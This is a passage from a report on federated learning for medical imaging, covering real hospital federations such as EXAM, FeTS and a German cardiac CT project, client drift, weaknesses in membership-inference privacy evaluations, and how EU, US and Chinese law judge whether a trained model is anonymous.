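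Santos and Keane cite a 2024 review of healthcare studies in which only 5.2% involved real clinical application. The newest count, *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026), covers work published up to August 2026 and reports that six of 68 studies (8.8%) ran across real sites. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review from January 2026, puts the share reporting real-world clinical deployment at 13%. Real federations are a small minority in all three reviews, but the reviews cover different fields and define "real" differently, so the figures do not show that the share is growing.

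*Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026) has a separate category, "partially distributed", for studies that use several datasets or stand-in sites to approximate real hospitals.

Researchers often make simulated hospitals differ by dividing the data with a Dirichlet distribution, a random method in which a number called α sets how uneven the shares are. In *Hybrid one-shot and vertical federated learning framework for privacy-preserving brain tumor classification*, Adhi Siva M. and Chowdhary (2026) divided 5,000 brain MRI images among five simulated hospitals this way. At α = 0.1, one hospital received 3,460 images and two received one each.

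Splitting one dataset to simulate several hospitals produces uneven image counts, but *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* (2026) acknowledges that it cannot fully reproduce differences in scanner settings, patients' ages, cancer rates and how doctors label the images.

In simulations, researchers can also train on the pooled data and measure how much federation reduces performance. According to Shi and colleagues, an early study on public brain tumour scans found that federated training reached 99% of the performance of pooled training. Researchers can seldom make this comparison in real federations, which usually exist because pooling is not allowed.

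### Four federations across real hospitals

EXAM and FeTS are the best-known imaging federations. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) describe EXAM in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, and Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) describe FeTS in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Germany. The best-documented project of 2026 is TheODen, a system for tissue slides. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) ran it at three German hospitals and describe it in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*.

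| Project | Hospitals | Data | Gain from federation | Compared with pooled data | Protections besides keeping data in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 20 | 16,148 COVID-19 cases | AUC of 0.920, compared with 0.795 for single-site models | Not measured | Sending only part of each update (tested) |
| FeTS | 71 | MRI of 6,314 brain tumour patients | Outlines 23% to 33% better than a public model's | Not measured | Encrypted connections, trusted execution environments |
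| Cardiac CT | 8 | 8,104 CT scans | Error of 2.5 mm on outside scans, compared with 15.5 mm for single-site models | Not measured | Encrypted connections, passwords, approved addresses |
| TheODen | 3 | Public tissue slides | Better than any single hospital's model | Overlap score of 0.754, compared with 0.719 | Firewalls kept closed |

EXAM predicted how much oxygen a patient arriving with COVID-19 symptoms would need over the next 24 and 72 hours, using a chest X-ray, vital signs and blood tests. The single-site figure of 0.795 is the average for models tested on their own hospital's patients. It fell to 0.667 when Dayan and colleagues tested those models on patients from all the hospitals. At the largest independent test hospital, the shared model identified 95% of the patients who needed mechanical ventilation or died within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out those outcomes for 88% of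 the others.

The team also showed that EXAM worked about as well when hospitals sent only a quarter of their weight changes. The team groups this partial sharing with differential privacy techniques, but it gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy unless the hospital also adds suitable noise.

FeTS trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour. Compared with a model trained on public scans of only 231 patients, it was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. The result is good evidence that training on more patients helps, but it doesn't show how much a large hospital gained over training on its own scans alone.

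Babendererde and colleagues put copies of public slides at university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig to test TheODen's network before using patients' data. The project therefore had real hospitals, firewalls and internet connections but no private data to protect, a combination that has no obvious place on Santos and Keane's scale.

TheODen is also the only one of the four to compare its federated model with one trained on pooled data, which was possible because the data were public. The federated model scored slightly higher, but the bowel cancer experiment had only 12 training cases, so the difference may be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that federation caused no obvious loss in performance.

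A larger project on newborns has so far had less detailed coverage. *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), a press release carried by the German science news service idw, reports that a team trained a model to locate breathing tubes, using almost 3,000 X-rays from 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries. In newborns, models trained on adults were off by an average of 4.30 cm, and the new model by 0.67 cm. Training on newborns clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of federation, because a model trained at only one of the 30 units might also have done much better than the adult models.

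### What it took to connect eight hospitals

Tölle and colleagues give the fullest account of the practical work. Their model helps doctors plan catheter-based replacement of a narrowed aortic valve. It marks calcium deposits, a thin wall near the heart's electrical pathways, and the points used to size the artificial valve.

The first step was ethics review. Committees in seven cities waived formal approval because the scans came from past routine care, and no separate decision was required in Berlin once another committee had granted a waiver. Six of the committees' reference numbers date from 2021 and the seventh from 2024, and the paper appeared in February 2025. It doesn't report the total hours spent, but these dates suggest the project took several years.

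The hospitals then had to get the scans out of their own archives. Some archives could not export large numbers of files automatically, so part of the data never reached the project. Names for the same type of scan varied even within one hospital, which made it hard to find the right series for each patient. Field of view and spacing varied too, so each site needed its own preparation software.

All the hospitals bought the same model of computer, but local rules required a different installation at each one. Setup took many conference calls. The hospitals' networks allowed only outgoing connections, so the server in Heidelberg could not start anything at a hospital. Instead, each hospital's machine regularly checked the server for work.

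TheODen deals with firewalls in a similar way, using a relay on the open internet that the hospitals and the server connect to. A hospital can join with two lines of code and a five-line settings file. Training took almost 14 hours on the breast cancer slides and 2.5 hours on the smaller bowel cancer set, slowed mainly by the Wi-Fi connection at one site. Babendererde and colleagues see it as an advantage that joining requires no coordination with the hospital's IT department, but the department may disagree because it is responsible for knowing which programs exchange data with the outside.

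Few of the 8,104 scans in the cardiac project were labelled: 251 had the valve and artery points marked, 116 the thin wall and 118 the calcium. The team first trained a separate convolutional network (a U-Net) for each task on the labelled scans. These networks then labelled the remaining scans, and a transformer learned all three tasks from their predictions. The table shows results at hospitals whose data was not used to train the models.

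| Model | Valve and artery points (error) | Thin wall (error) | Calcium (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, one hospital | 4.27 mm | 4.30 mm | 0.644 |
| U-Net, federated | 3.75 mm | 3.75 mm | 0.391 |
| Transformer, one hospital | 4.89 mm | 4.06 mm | 0.466 |
| Transformer, federated | 3.98 mm | 3.30 mm | 0.692 |
| Transformer, federated, also using unlabelled scans | 3.54 mm | 3.29 mm | 0.670 |

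Most of these gains are modest. The large gain in the earlier table came from a public collection of heart scans taken for a different purpose, where single-hospital U-Nets failed badly and the federated U-Net did not. Doctors from the participating hospitals who marked scans from that collection differed from their own average by 2.6 mm, so the federated U-Net's markings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's.

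### How differences between hospitals harm a shared model

A shared model can perform worse when hospitals' scans or patients differ, because training at each hospital moves the weights towards values that suit that hospital's data. In a simple example, a model has one weight, w, and two hospitals have equal numbers of scans. Hospital A's error is 4w², which is lowest at w = 0. Hospital B has a different scanner, and its error is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Their combined error is lowest at w = 0.2.

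| | w | A's error | B's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both together | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Average after each hospital trains fully | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

If each hospital takes one small step before averaging, the weight moves towards 0.2 over many rounds. If each trains until its own error is minimised, hospital A sends 0, hospital B sends 1 and the average is 0.5. The next round gives 0.5 again, so more rounds do not help. Researchers call this client drift. Averaging more often reduces it but requires more communication.

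*A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* (2026) lists scanner manufacturer, magnetic field strength, type of MRI sequence, image resolution and patient demographics as sources of differences between hospitals' data. It warns that together these differences may destabilise training in more complex ways than an uneven mix of diagnoses would.

Real examples are harder to interpret. In the bowel cancer experiment, Cologne and Essen trained on slides from Cologne and had overlap scores of 0.822 and 0.748. Leipzig trained on slides from Munich and scored 0.691. Babendererde and colleagues suggest that client drift may explain the lower score. This is plausible, but the gap between hospitals was wider on the breast cancer slides (0.661 to 0.854), which the researchers didn't assign by hospital of origin. With so few cases, some test slides may have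 been harder, which could explain the gaps.

In the cardiac project, the U-Net's score on the calcium task at outside hospitals fell from 0.644 to 0.391 with federated training, while the transformer's rose from 0.466 to 0.692. Tölle and colleagues do not establish why the U-Net's score fell. A hospital should compare the shared model with its own before switching, because the shared model may perform worse.

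Labels can differ as much as images. The cardiac team gave every hospital written and video instructions but still found systematic differences between annotators. At least one set of labels had the upper and lower points of the thin wall swapped. In a pooled project, someone could have spotted this by looking at the scans. The team instead found it by comparing only the positions of the points relative to one another, so no one had to share an image.

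A hospital with few patients may have little influence on the averaged model. Ellrott and colleagues list unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the drawbacks of federated learning. Shi and colleagues describe a test on kidney cancer slides in which a fairer way of weighting the institutions raised accuracy at the smallest one from 75.3% to 83.5%.

Other methods make the images more alike before training. HarmoFL, also covered by Shi and colleagues, splits each image into one part that mostly carries its general appearance and another that carries its structure, then standardises only the first. On prostate MRI from three public datasets, its overlap score was 94.3%, against 91.0% to 92.8% for other federated methods.

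### What an attack success rate near 50% leaves out

Shi and colleagues found that 36 of the 68 studies they reviewed (53%) relied on keeping data in place as their only privacy protection. Other researchers add protections and test them by attacking their own systems, but they often report only the attacks' average success rate.

In *FedIHRAS*, Serrano, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) simulated four hospitals using four public chest X-ray collections. With differential privacy and secure aggregation, membership inference was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% without these protections. An attack that tried to infer general properties of the data was right 48.7% of the time. Because guessing would be right half the time, they call this near-chance accuracy a relevant guarantee for complying with privacy law. Adhi Siva M. and Chowdhary report 51.2% for membership inference on their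 five simulated hospitals.

An average this close to 50% can still hide patients whom the attack identifies every time. Suppose researchers test equal numbers of members and non-members, and the attack flags a share s of the members, never flags a non-member by mistake, and answers "no" for everyone else. Its accuracy is

(1 + s) / 2

An accuracy of 52.3% then corresponds to s = 4.6%, which would be about 28,000 of the 611,990 images in Serrano and colleagues' training data. An accuracy of 51.2% corresponds to s = 2.4%, which would be 120 of Adhi Siva M. and Chowdhary's 5,000 images. Nothing suggests that either attack behaved this way, but we can't rule it out from the averages. Knolle and colleagues found this pattern in real medical models.

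A sound differential privacy guarantee would rule it out and so be much better evidence than the attack results. Serrano and colleagues' guarantee is hard to assess because they give ε as 0.8 in the text and 0.5 in the tables. Their method also sets the noise to protect single images, and one of the four collections, MIMIC-CXR, averages almost six images per patient. At ε = 0.8 per image, the simple formula, which multiplies ε by the number of images, gives a patient with six images an ε of 4.8.

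Adhi Siva M. and Chowdhary's privacy guarantee has a more basic problem. For each diagnosis, each simulated hospital sends a noisy average of the features its network computes. They calculate the necessary noise from a cap on the gradients, which doesn't cap the features. They also account only for a scan's direct effect on the average, although that scan helped train the network that computes all the features. One patient could therefore affect the result more than the noise allows for.

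They describe the limits of their tests more carefully than many do. They did not test property inference, attacks on the encrypted part of their method, or attackers who adapt to the defence, and they say their results don't prove the system is ready for hospitals.

Public statements can also sound more reassuring than the experimental results. idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026), a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release about Raggio's research group, says the group's results show that hospitals can use federated learning securely. But in the group's security study, a coordinator could often tell which centre had used a given scan unless secure aggregation hid each centre's updates.

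A more useful evaluation would report results at a very low false-positive rate and for the most exposed patients, and specify whether the attacker sees individual updates or only the finished model.

### Is trust between hospitals enough?

Tölle and colleagues assumed an "honest environment". Their hospitals knew one another, shared a research goal and worked under strict privacy rules. The researchers did not use differential privacy, secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, and left these to future work.

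There is a good case for this choice. University hospitals have little to gain from attacking their partners' updates, since they already hold similar data. Every added protection also has drawbacks, and differential privacy might have ruined a model with only 116 labelled examples for one of its tasks. The realistic alternative was probably no shared model or a central archive of all 8,104 scans, which would have been a much better target for thieves.

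Trust in the partner hospitals does not protect against an intruder on the server, and it is harder to maintain as a federation grows. Eight hospitals in one national research network may know one another well, but FeTS had 71 sites on six continents, and Pati and colleagues relied on trusted execution environments as well as personal contacts.

The stronger objection concerns people outside the federation. Tölle and colleagues published the weights of their final model so that other researchers could build on it. Anyone can now download and study the model, and no contract between the hospitals restricts what outsiders do with it. All the patients in the hospitals' data had received a new aortic valve, so confirming that a patient was included would reveal that operation, much as confirming Mrs Keller's inclusion would reveal her sarcoidosis.

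The team acknowledges that the final weights could be attacked, and argues that large datasets, measures against overfitting and learning from other models' answers reduce this risk. These measures probably help, but they provide no guarantee, and the transformer was still trained on the patients' own scans. The model's actual risk is unknown, because there is no sign that anyone has attacked it, and most of the membership experiments on medical images tested models that give diagnoses, whereas this one marks points on a scan.

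The hospitals' ethics boards allowed the project to use scans without patients' consent because no participant would receive any data. Participants would not receive the scans themselves, but model updates and weights can carry some of the same information.

Contracts and secure connections are reasonable protection against partners in a small federation that does not release its model. Secure aggregation would also reduce the need to trust the server, and it adds little computation. Before publishing a model trained only on patients who share a sensitive diagnosis, hospitals need either differential privacy or a membership inference test focused on the most exposed patients.

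### What is running now

Some of these networks are meant to last. The cardiac project's machines and software remain in place for further studies by the German Centre for Cardiovascular Research, and more hospitals are joining. Babendererde and colleagues also cite federated training in a separate Germany-wide radiology project.

EUCAIM is building a shared European infrastructure for cancer images. A newer project, UNICA, is working with it to add other clinical data and connect more hospitals. In the interview *Com pot aprendre una IA de les dades de molts hospitals*, Pastor (2026), who leads UNICA's work at a university in Valencia, says that federated learning needs additional security and privacy measures. Much of UNICA's work is on software that translates each hospital's records into a common format, which addresses the same kind of problem that slowed the cardiac project.

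Clinical use is much less advanced. The 13% of studies that reported "real-world clinical deployment" did not necessarily produce a model that doctors now use to treat patients, since a model can be trained inside a hospital's network without being used in care. EXAM and FeTS published their results as research in 2021 and 2022, and TheODen has not yet trained on data from hospitals' own patients. Pastor expects individual patients to notice improvements from UNICA in two to five years.

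## How regulators judge whether a model is anonymous

A model that can reveal information about the patients it was trained on may legally count as personal data, just as their scans do. European regulators decide case by case, based on how likely it is that someone could extract a patient's information from the model. US health privacy rules focus on the training data and barely address what a model may reveal later.

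### What a hospital may do with a model

Suppose hospital C is in the EU and wants to sell the sarcoidosis model to a software company. If the model is anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to the sale. If the model contains personal data, selling it means disclosing health data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for the sale and an exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing such data. The company takes on duties to the patients, and a theft of the weights may be a reportable data breach. Even if the hospital deleted the scans, it would still have duties to the patients because it would still hold their personal data in the model.

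The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. The EDPB expects anyone who deploys a model containing personal data to check that the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer broke the law but then made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous.

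### The European test

The GDPR covers information about anyone who is identified or identifiable. To decide whether a person is identifiable, regulators consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation responsible for the data or by anyone else. They take account of cost, time and available technology, so a model judged anonymous today could lose that status once someone publishes an attack that takes less time or money.

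In 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a trained model always falls outside this definition. The EDPB answered that it does not, because the weights can retain information about training patients even if nobody designed the model to give it out. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. Someone extracts personal data directly from the weights.
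2. Someone obtains such data from the model's answers, deliberately or by accident.

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It tells regulators to consider how unusual the training records are, who can access the model and what else those people may know. A public model may have to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks included in that test.

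The developer also has to document all this. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without showing that the model leaks personal data. The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's stricter rules on health data, which also apply.

### The same data in different hands

A company that buys the sarcoidosis model may be unable to identify anyone, while hospital C still has the patients' names and scans. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar situation in September 2025, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of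 names.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. In the full judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, it explained that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if the company could neither undo the coding nor find out who wrote them by other means, such as cross-checking. The risk of identification is insignificant if the law prohibits identifying the person or if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

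But data that are anonymous for one holder can become personal again when that holder passes them on. If the software company published the sarcoidosis model, an insurer with Mrs Keller's X-ray could download it and test whether she was in the training data. If the insurer is reasonably likely to succeed, the Court's reasoning suggests that the weights are personal data for the insurer and, with respect to that release, for the company too. This extends the ruling by analogy, since the case was about written comments, not models.

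The EDPB addressed the ruling in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), under which whether data is anonymous may vary from one organisation to another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the final version will replace the 2014 advice that regulators were still using when the EDPB issued its opinion on AI models. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

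The EU's definition of personal data may also change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, and the EU's data protection supervisor warned that the change would narrow it significantly. In October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). However, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) calls the agreed definition "relative". The two descriptions may be compatible, because a September draft left the general definition alone but did not count pseudonymised data as personal data for an organisation unable to identify the person (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October,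 so the existing law still applied.

### Taking a model out of a secure environment

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will let researchers apply to use health records from across the EU. As adopted, its rules on research and other secondary uses apply from 26 March 2029 for most data, including electronic health records, and from 26 March 2031 for some types, such as genomic data.

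Researchers will have to work inside a secure processing environment, which admits only authorised people and logs their access. They may download only non-personal data, and the public body that grants access must check what they want to take out. The regulation also bans them from trying to re-identify patients.

A model trained there is checked before it leaves, and the reviewer must answer the same question as in Opinion 28/2024, whether the model is anonymous. The reviewer can't tell from the weight file and a good accuracy score alone. The file could even contain deliberately hidden scans, as in Li and colleagues' compression attack.

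### The American and Chinese rules

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, describe its two routes to de-identification:

- **Safe Harbor:** The hospital removes 18 types of identifier, such as names, record numbers and full-face photographs or comparable images. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.
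- **Expert Determination:** A qualified expert determines, and documents, that the risk of identification is very small.

Neither route was designed for leakage through a model. A hospital can follow the Safe Harbor list fully and still train a model that memorises the cleaned scans. Tonekaboni and colleagues think that evidence of a model reproducing patients' information could undermine the hospital's claim to have no actual knowledge, but they consider the law uncertain. The expert route is more flexible because an expert could attack the finished model before approving its release. The rule doesn't require this, and it sets no figure for a "very small" risk.

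Patients may also find it hard to sue. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (Tian and Ning, 2026) describes Dinerstein v. Google, in which a Chicago hospital had given Google years of de-identified records to train a predictive algorithm. An appeals court dismissed the claim because the harm was not concrete enough.

China classes medical information as sensitive and requires separate consent to process it, but Tian and Ning find no settled legal definition of health information. China's Personal Information Protection Law defines anonymisation as processing after which nobody can identify the person or restore the data. Read literally, this definition is stricter than the European test because it does not mention reasonable effort. A model that leaked even one patient's scan would have difficulty meeting it.

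### An X-ray classifier and an MRI generator

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is trained on 50,000 patients, and a membership inference attack works almost perfectly on 1 in 1,000 of them and barely at all on the rest. On average, the attack does little better than guessing. But the European anonymity test protects every person in the training data, so the regulator has to consider the 50 exposed patients.

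An attacker who uses membership inference must already have a patient's scan and name, but still learns something new about that patient. The EDPB also lists membership inference among the attacks that developers should test for. The hospital would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that the model identifies nobody because the attacker already has the scan and name. It could better argue that few people have both the scan and a reason to run the attack. This argument could succeed for a model behind a restricted service, but it is much less convincing for published weights, since Knolle and colleagues attacked public X-ray models on an ordinary computer.

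Tonekaboni and colleagues imagine a user who asks the generator for a brain MRI "with mild motion artifact" and receives a near copy of a training patient's scan, without needing any information about the patient. The copy has no name attached, so the legal question is whether anyone likely to receive it could identify the patient. As in the earlier matching experiments, identification is fairly easy if the face is intact but requires a second, named scan if the image shows only the brain.

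The table gives the likeliest results, though a regulator could disagree with any of them.

| Test | X-ray classifier | MRI generator |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, published model | Probably not anonymous | Not anonymous if the face is intact; less certain for the brain alone |
| GDPR, model used only inside the hospital | Arguable: outsiders can't easily attack it, but the hospital has the named scans | The same |
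| HIPAA Safe Harbor | Probably passes if the hospital cleaned the training data properly | Probably fails if the face is intact; otherwise depends on what the hospital knows |
| HIPAA Expert Determination | Depends on whether the expert looks beyond the average | Depends on whether likely users could match the copy to a person |

Lawyers and engineers can disagree about these cases even when they accept the same measurements. Under the Court's ruling, a legal ban on identification can make the risk insignificant, whereas engineers usually assume that an attacker will ignore the law. They may also disagree about whether a low rate, such as one copy in 10,000 generated images, is negligible, since a user with a simple script could request that many images.

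The law also requires a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is anonymous, whereas engineers measure how much information it leaks. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that the risk depends on what an attacker must already know and what the model then reveals, and that testing and access controls should vary accordingly. This approach would guide hospitals better than a single label, but they still have to know whether the GDPR applies.

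### When a patient withdraws consent

Suppose Mrs Keller consented to the use of her X-ray and withdraws her consent a year after training. Under the GDPR, this does not make the earlier training unlawful. The hospital must stop using her X-ray for the project and, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it, erase it from the training set. It can normally keep the copy in her medical record.

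A patient's right to erasure may extend to the model's weights if they contain her personal data, but if the model is anonymous, the hospital has nothing more to erase. The GDPR makes an exception for scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, though that exception would be hard to invoke for a commercial product. Many hospitals don't rely on consent. The German cardiac CT project, for example, used scans under ethics waivers, so its patients had no consent to withdraw and would have to use other rights, such as the right to object.

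US patients have no general right to erasure under HIPAA, and revoking a permission does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. Regulators can still order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Under China's law, when deletion is technically difficult, the organisation must stop all processing except storage and security. If this rule were applied to a model containing personal information, the organisation would have to stop using the model.

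The surest way to remove Mrs Keller's influence is to retrain the model without her X-ray. Machine unlearning aims to achieve the same result with less work. In one method, the developer divides the 10,000 X-rays into ten groups before training, then trains a separate model on each group and averages the models' predictions. To remove Mrs Keller's influence, the developer retrains only her group's model without her X-ray, which takes about a tenth of the work. This works only if all her images were in that group. Each model also learns from only 1,000 X-rays, which may reduce accuracy.

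Other methods adjust the finished weights to cancel a record's influence. They work on existing models but usually can't prove that nothing remains. The developer can run a membership test afterwards. In the earlier example, the converted confidence averaged 2.0 for models trained on Mrs Keller's X-ray and 1.0 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 1.0 after unlearning is about seven times as likely for a model that never trained on her X-ray as for one that did. This is useful evidence, but another attack might still find traces of the X-ray. If the value fell to −1.0, the unusually low confidence could itself reveal that someone had removed the X-ray's influence.

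Unlearning also doesn't change copies of the model that other hospitals or members of the public have already downloaded. Anyone with both the original and the updated model could compare their answers to the patient's X-ray and work out that her data was used to train the original. Blocking certain outputs is even weaker because, as Tonekaboni and colleagues point out, the memorised information stays in the weights.

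### Whether regulators credit technical protections

Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA requires differential privacy or federated learning. The EDPB names differential privacy as an example of the techniques regulators should look for when they assess a model, but it sets no privacy budget, and no single measure on its list settles whether a model is anonymous. The EU's AI Act imposes risk-management duties on many medical AI products, but Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the Act sets no thresholds for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference.

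Federated learning can help a hospital meet its duty to share no more data than necessary, but it doesn't make the model anonymous, and it isn't on the EDPB's list of anonymity measures. The model update a hospital sends may be personal data if the coordinator could reasonably use it to identify a patient.

The law recognizes encryption more clearly than other privacy techniques, but as a security measure. The GDPR names it as an example of appropriate security, and a hospital need not notify individual patients of a breach if encryption makes the stolen data unreadable. Encrypted data are still personal data for whoever holds the key.

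A patient-level differential privacy guarantee with a small ε would be stronger evidence of anonymity than a list of failed attacks, because it also covers attacks that haven't been tried. It would also make erasure less pressing, although the GDPR has no rule that such a guarantee satisfies an erasure request.
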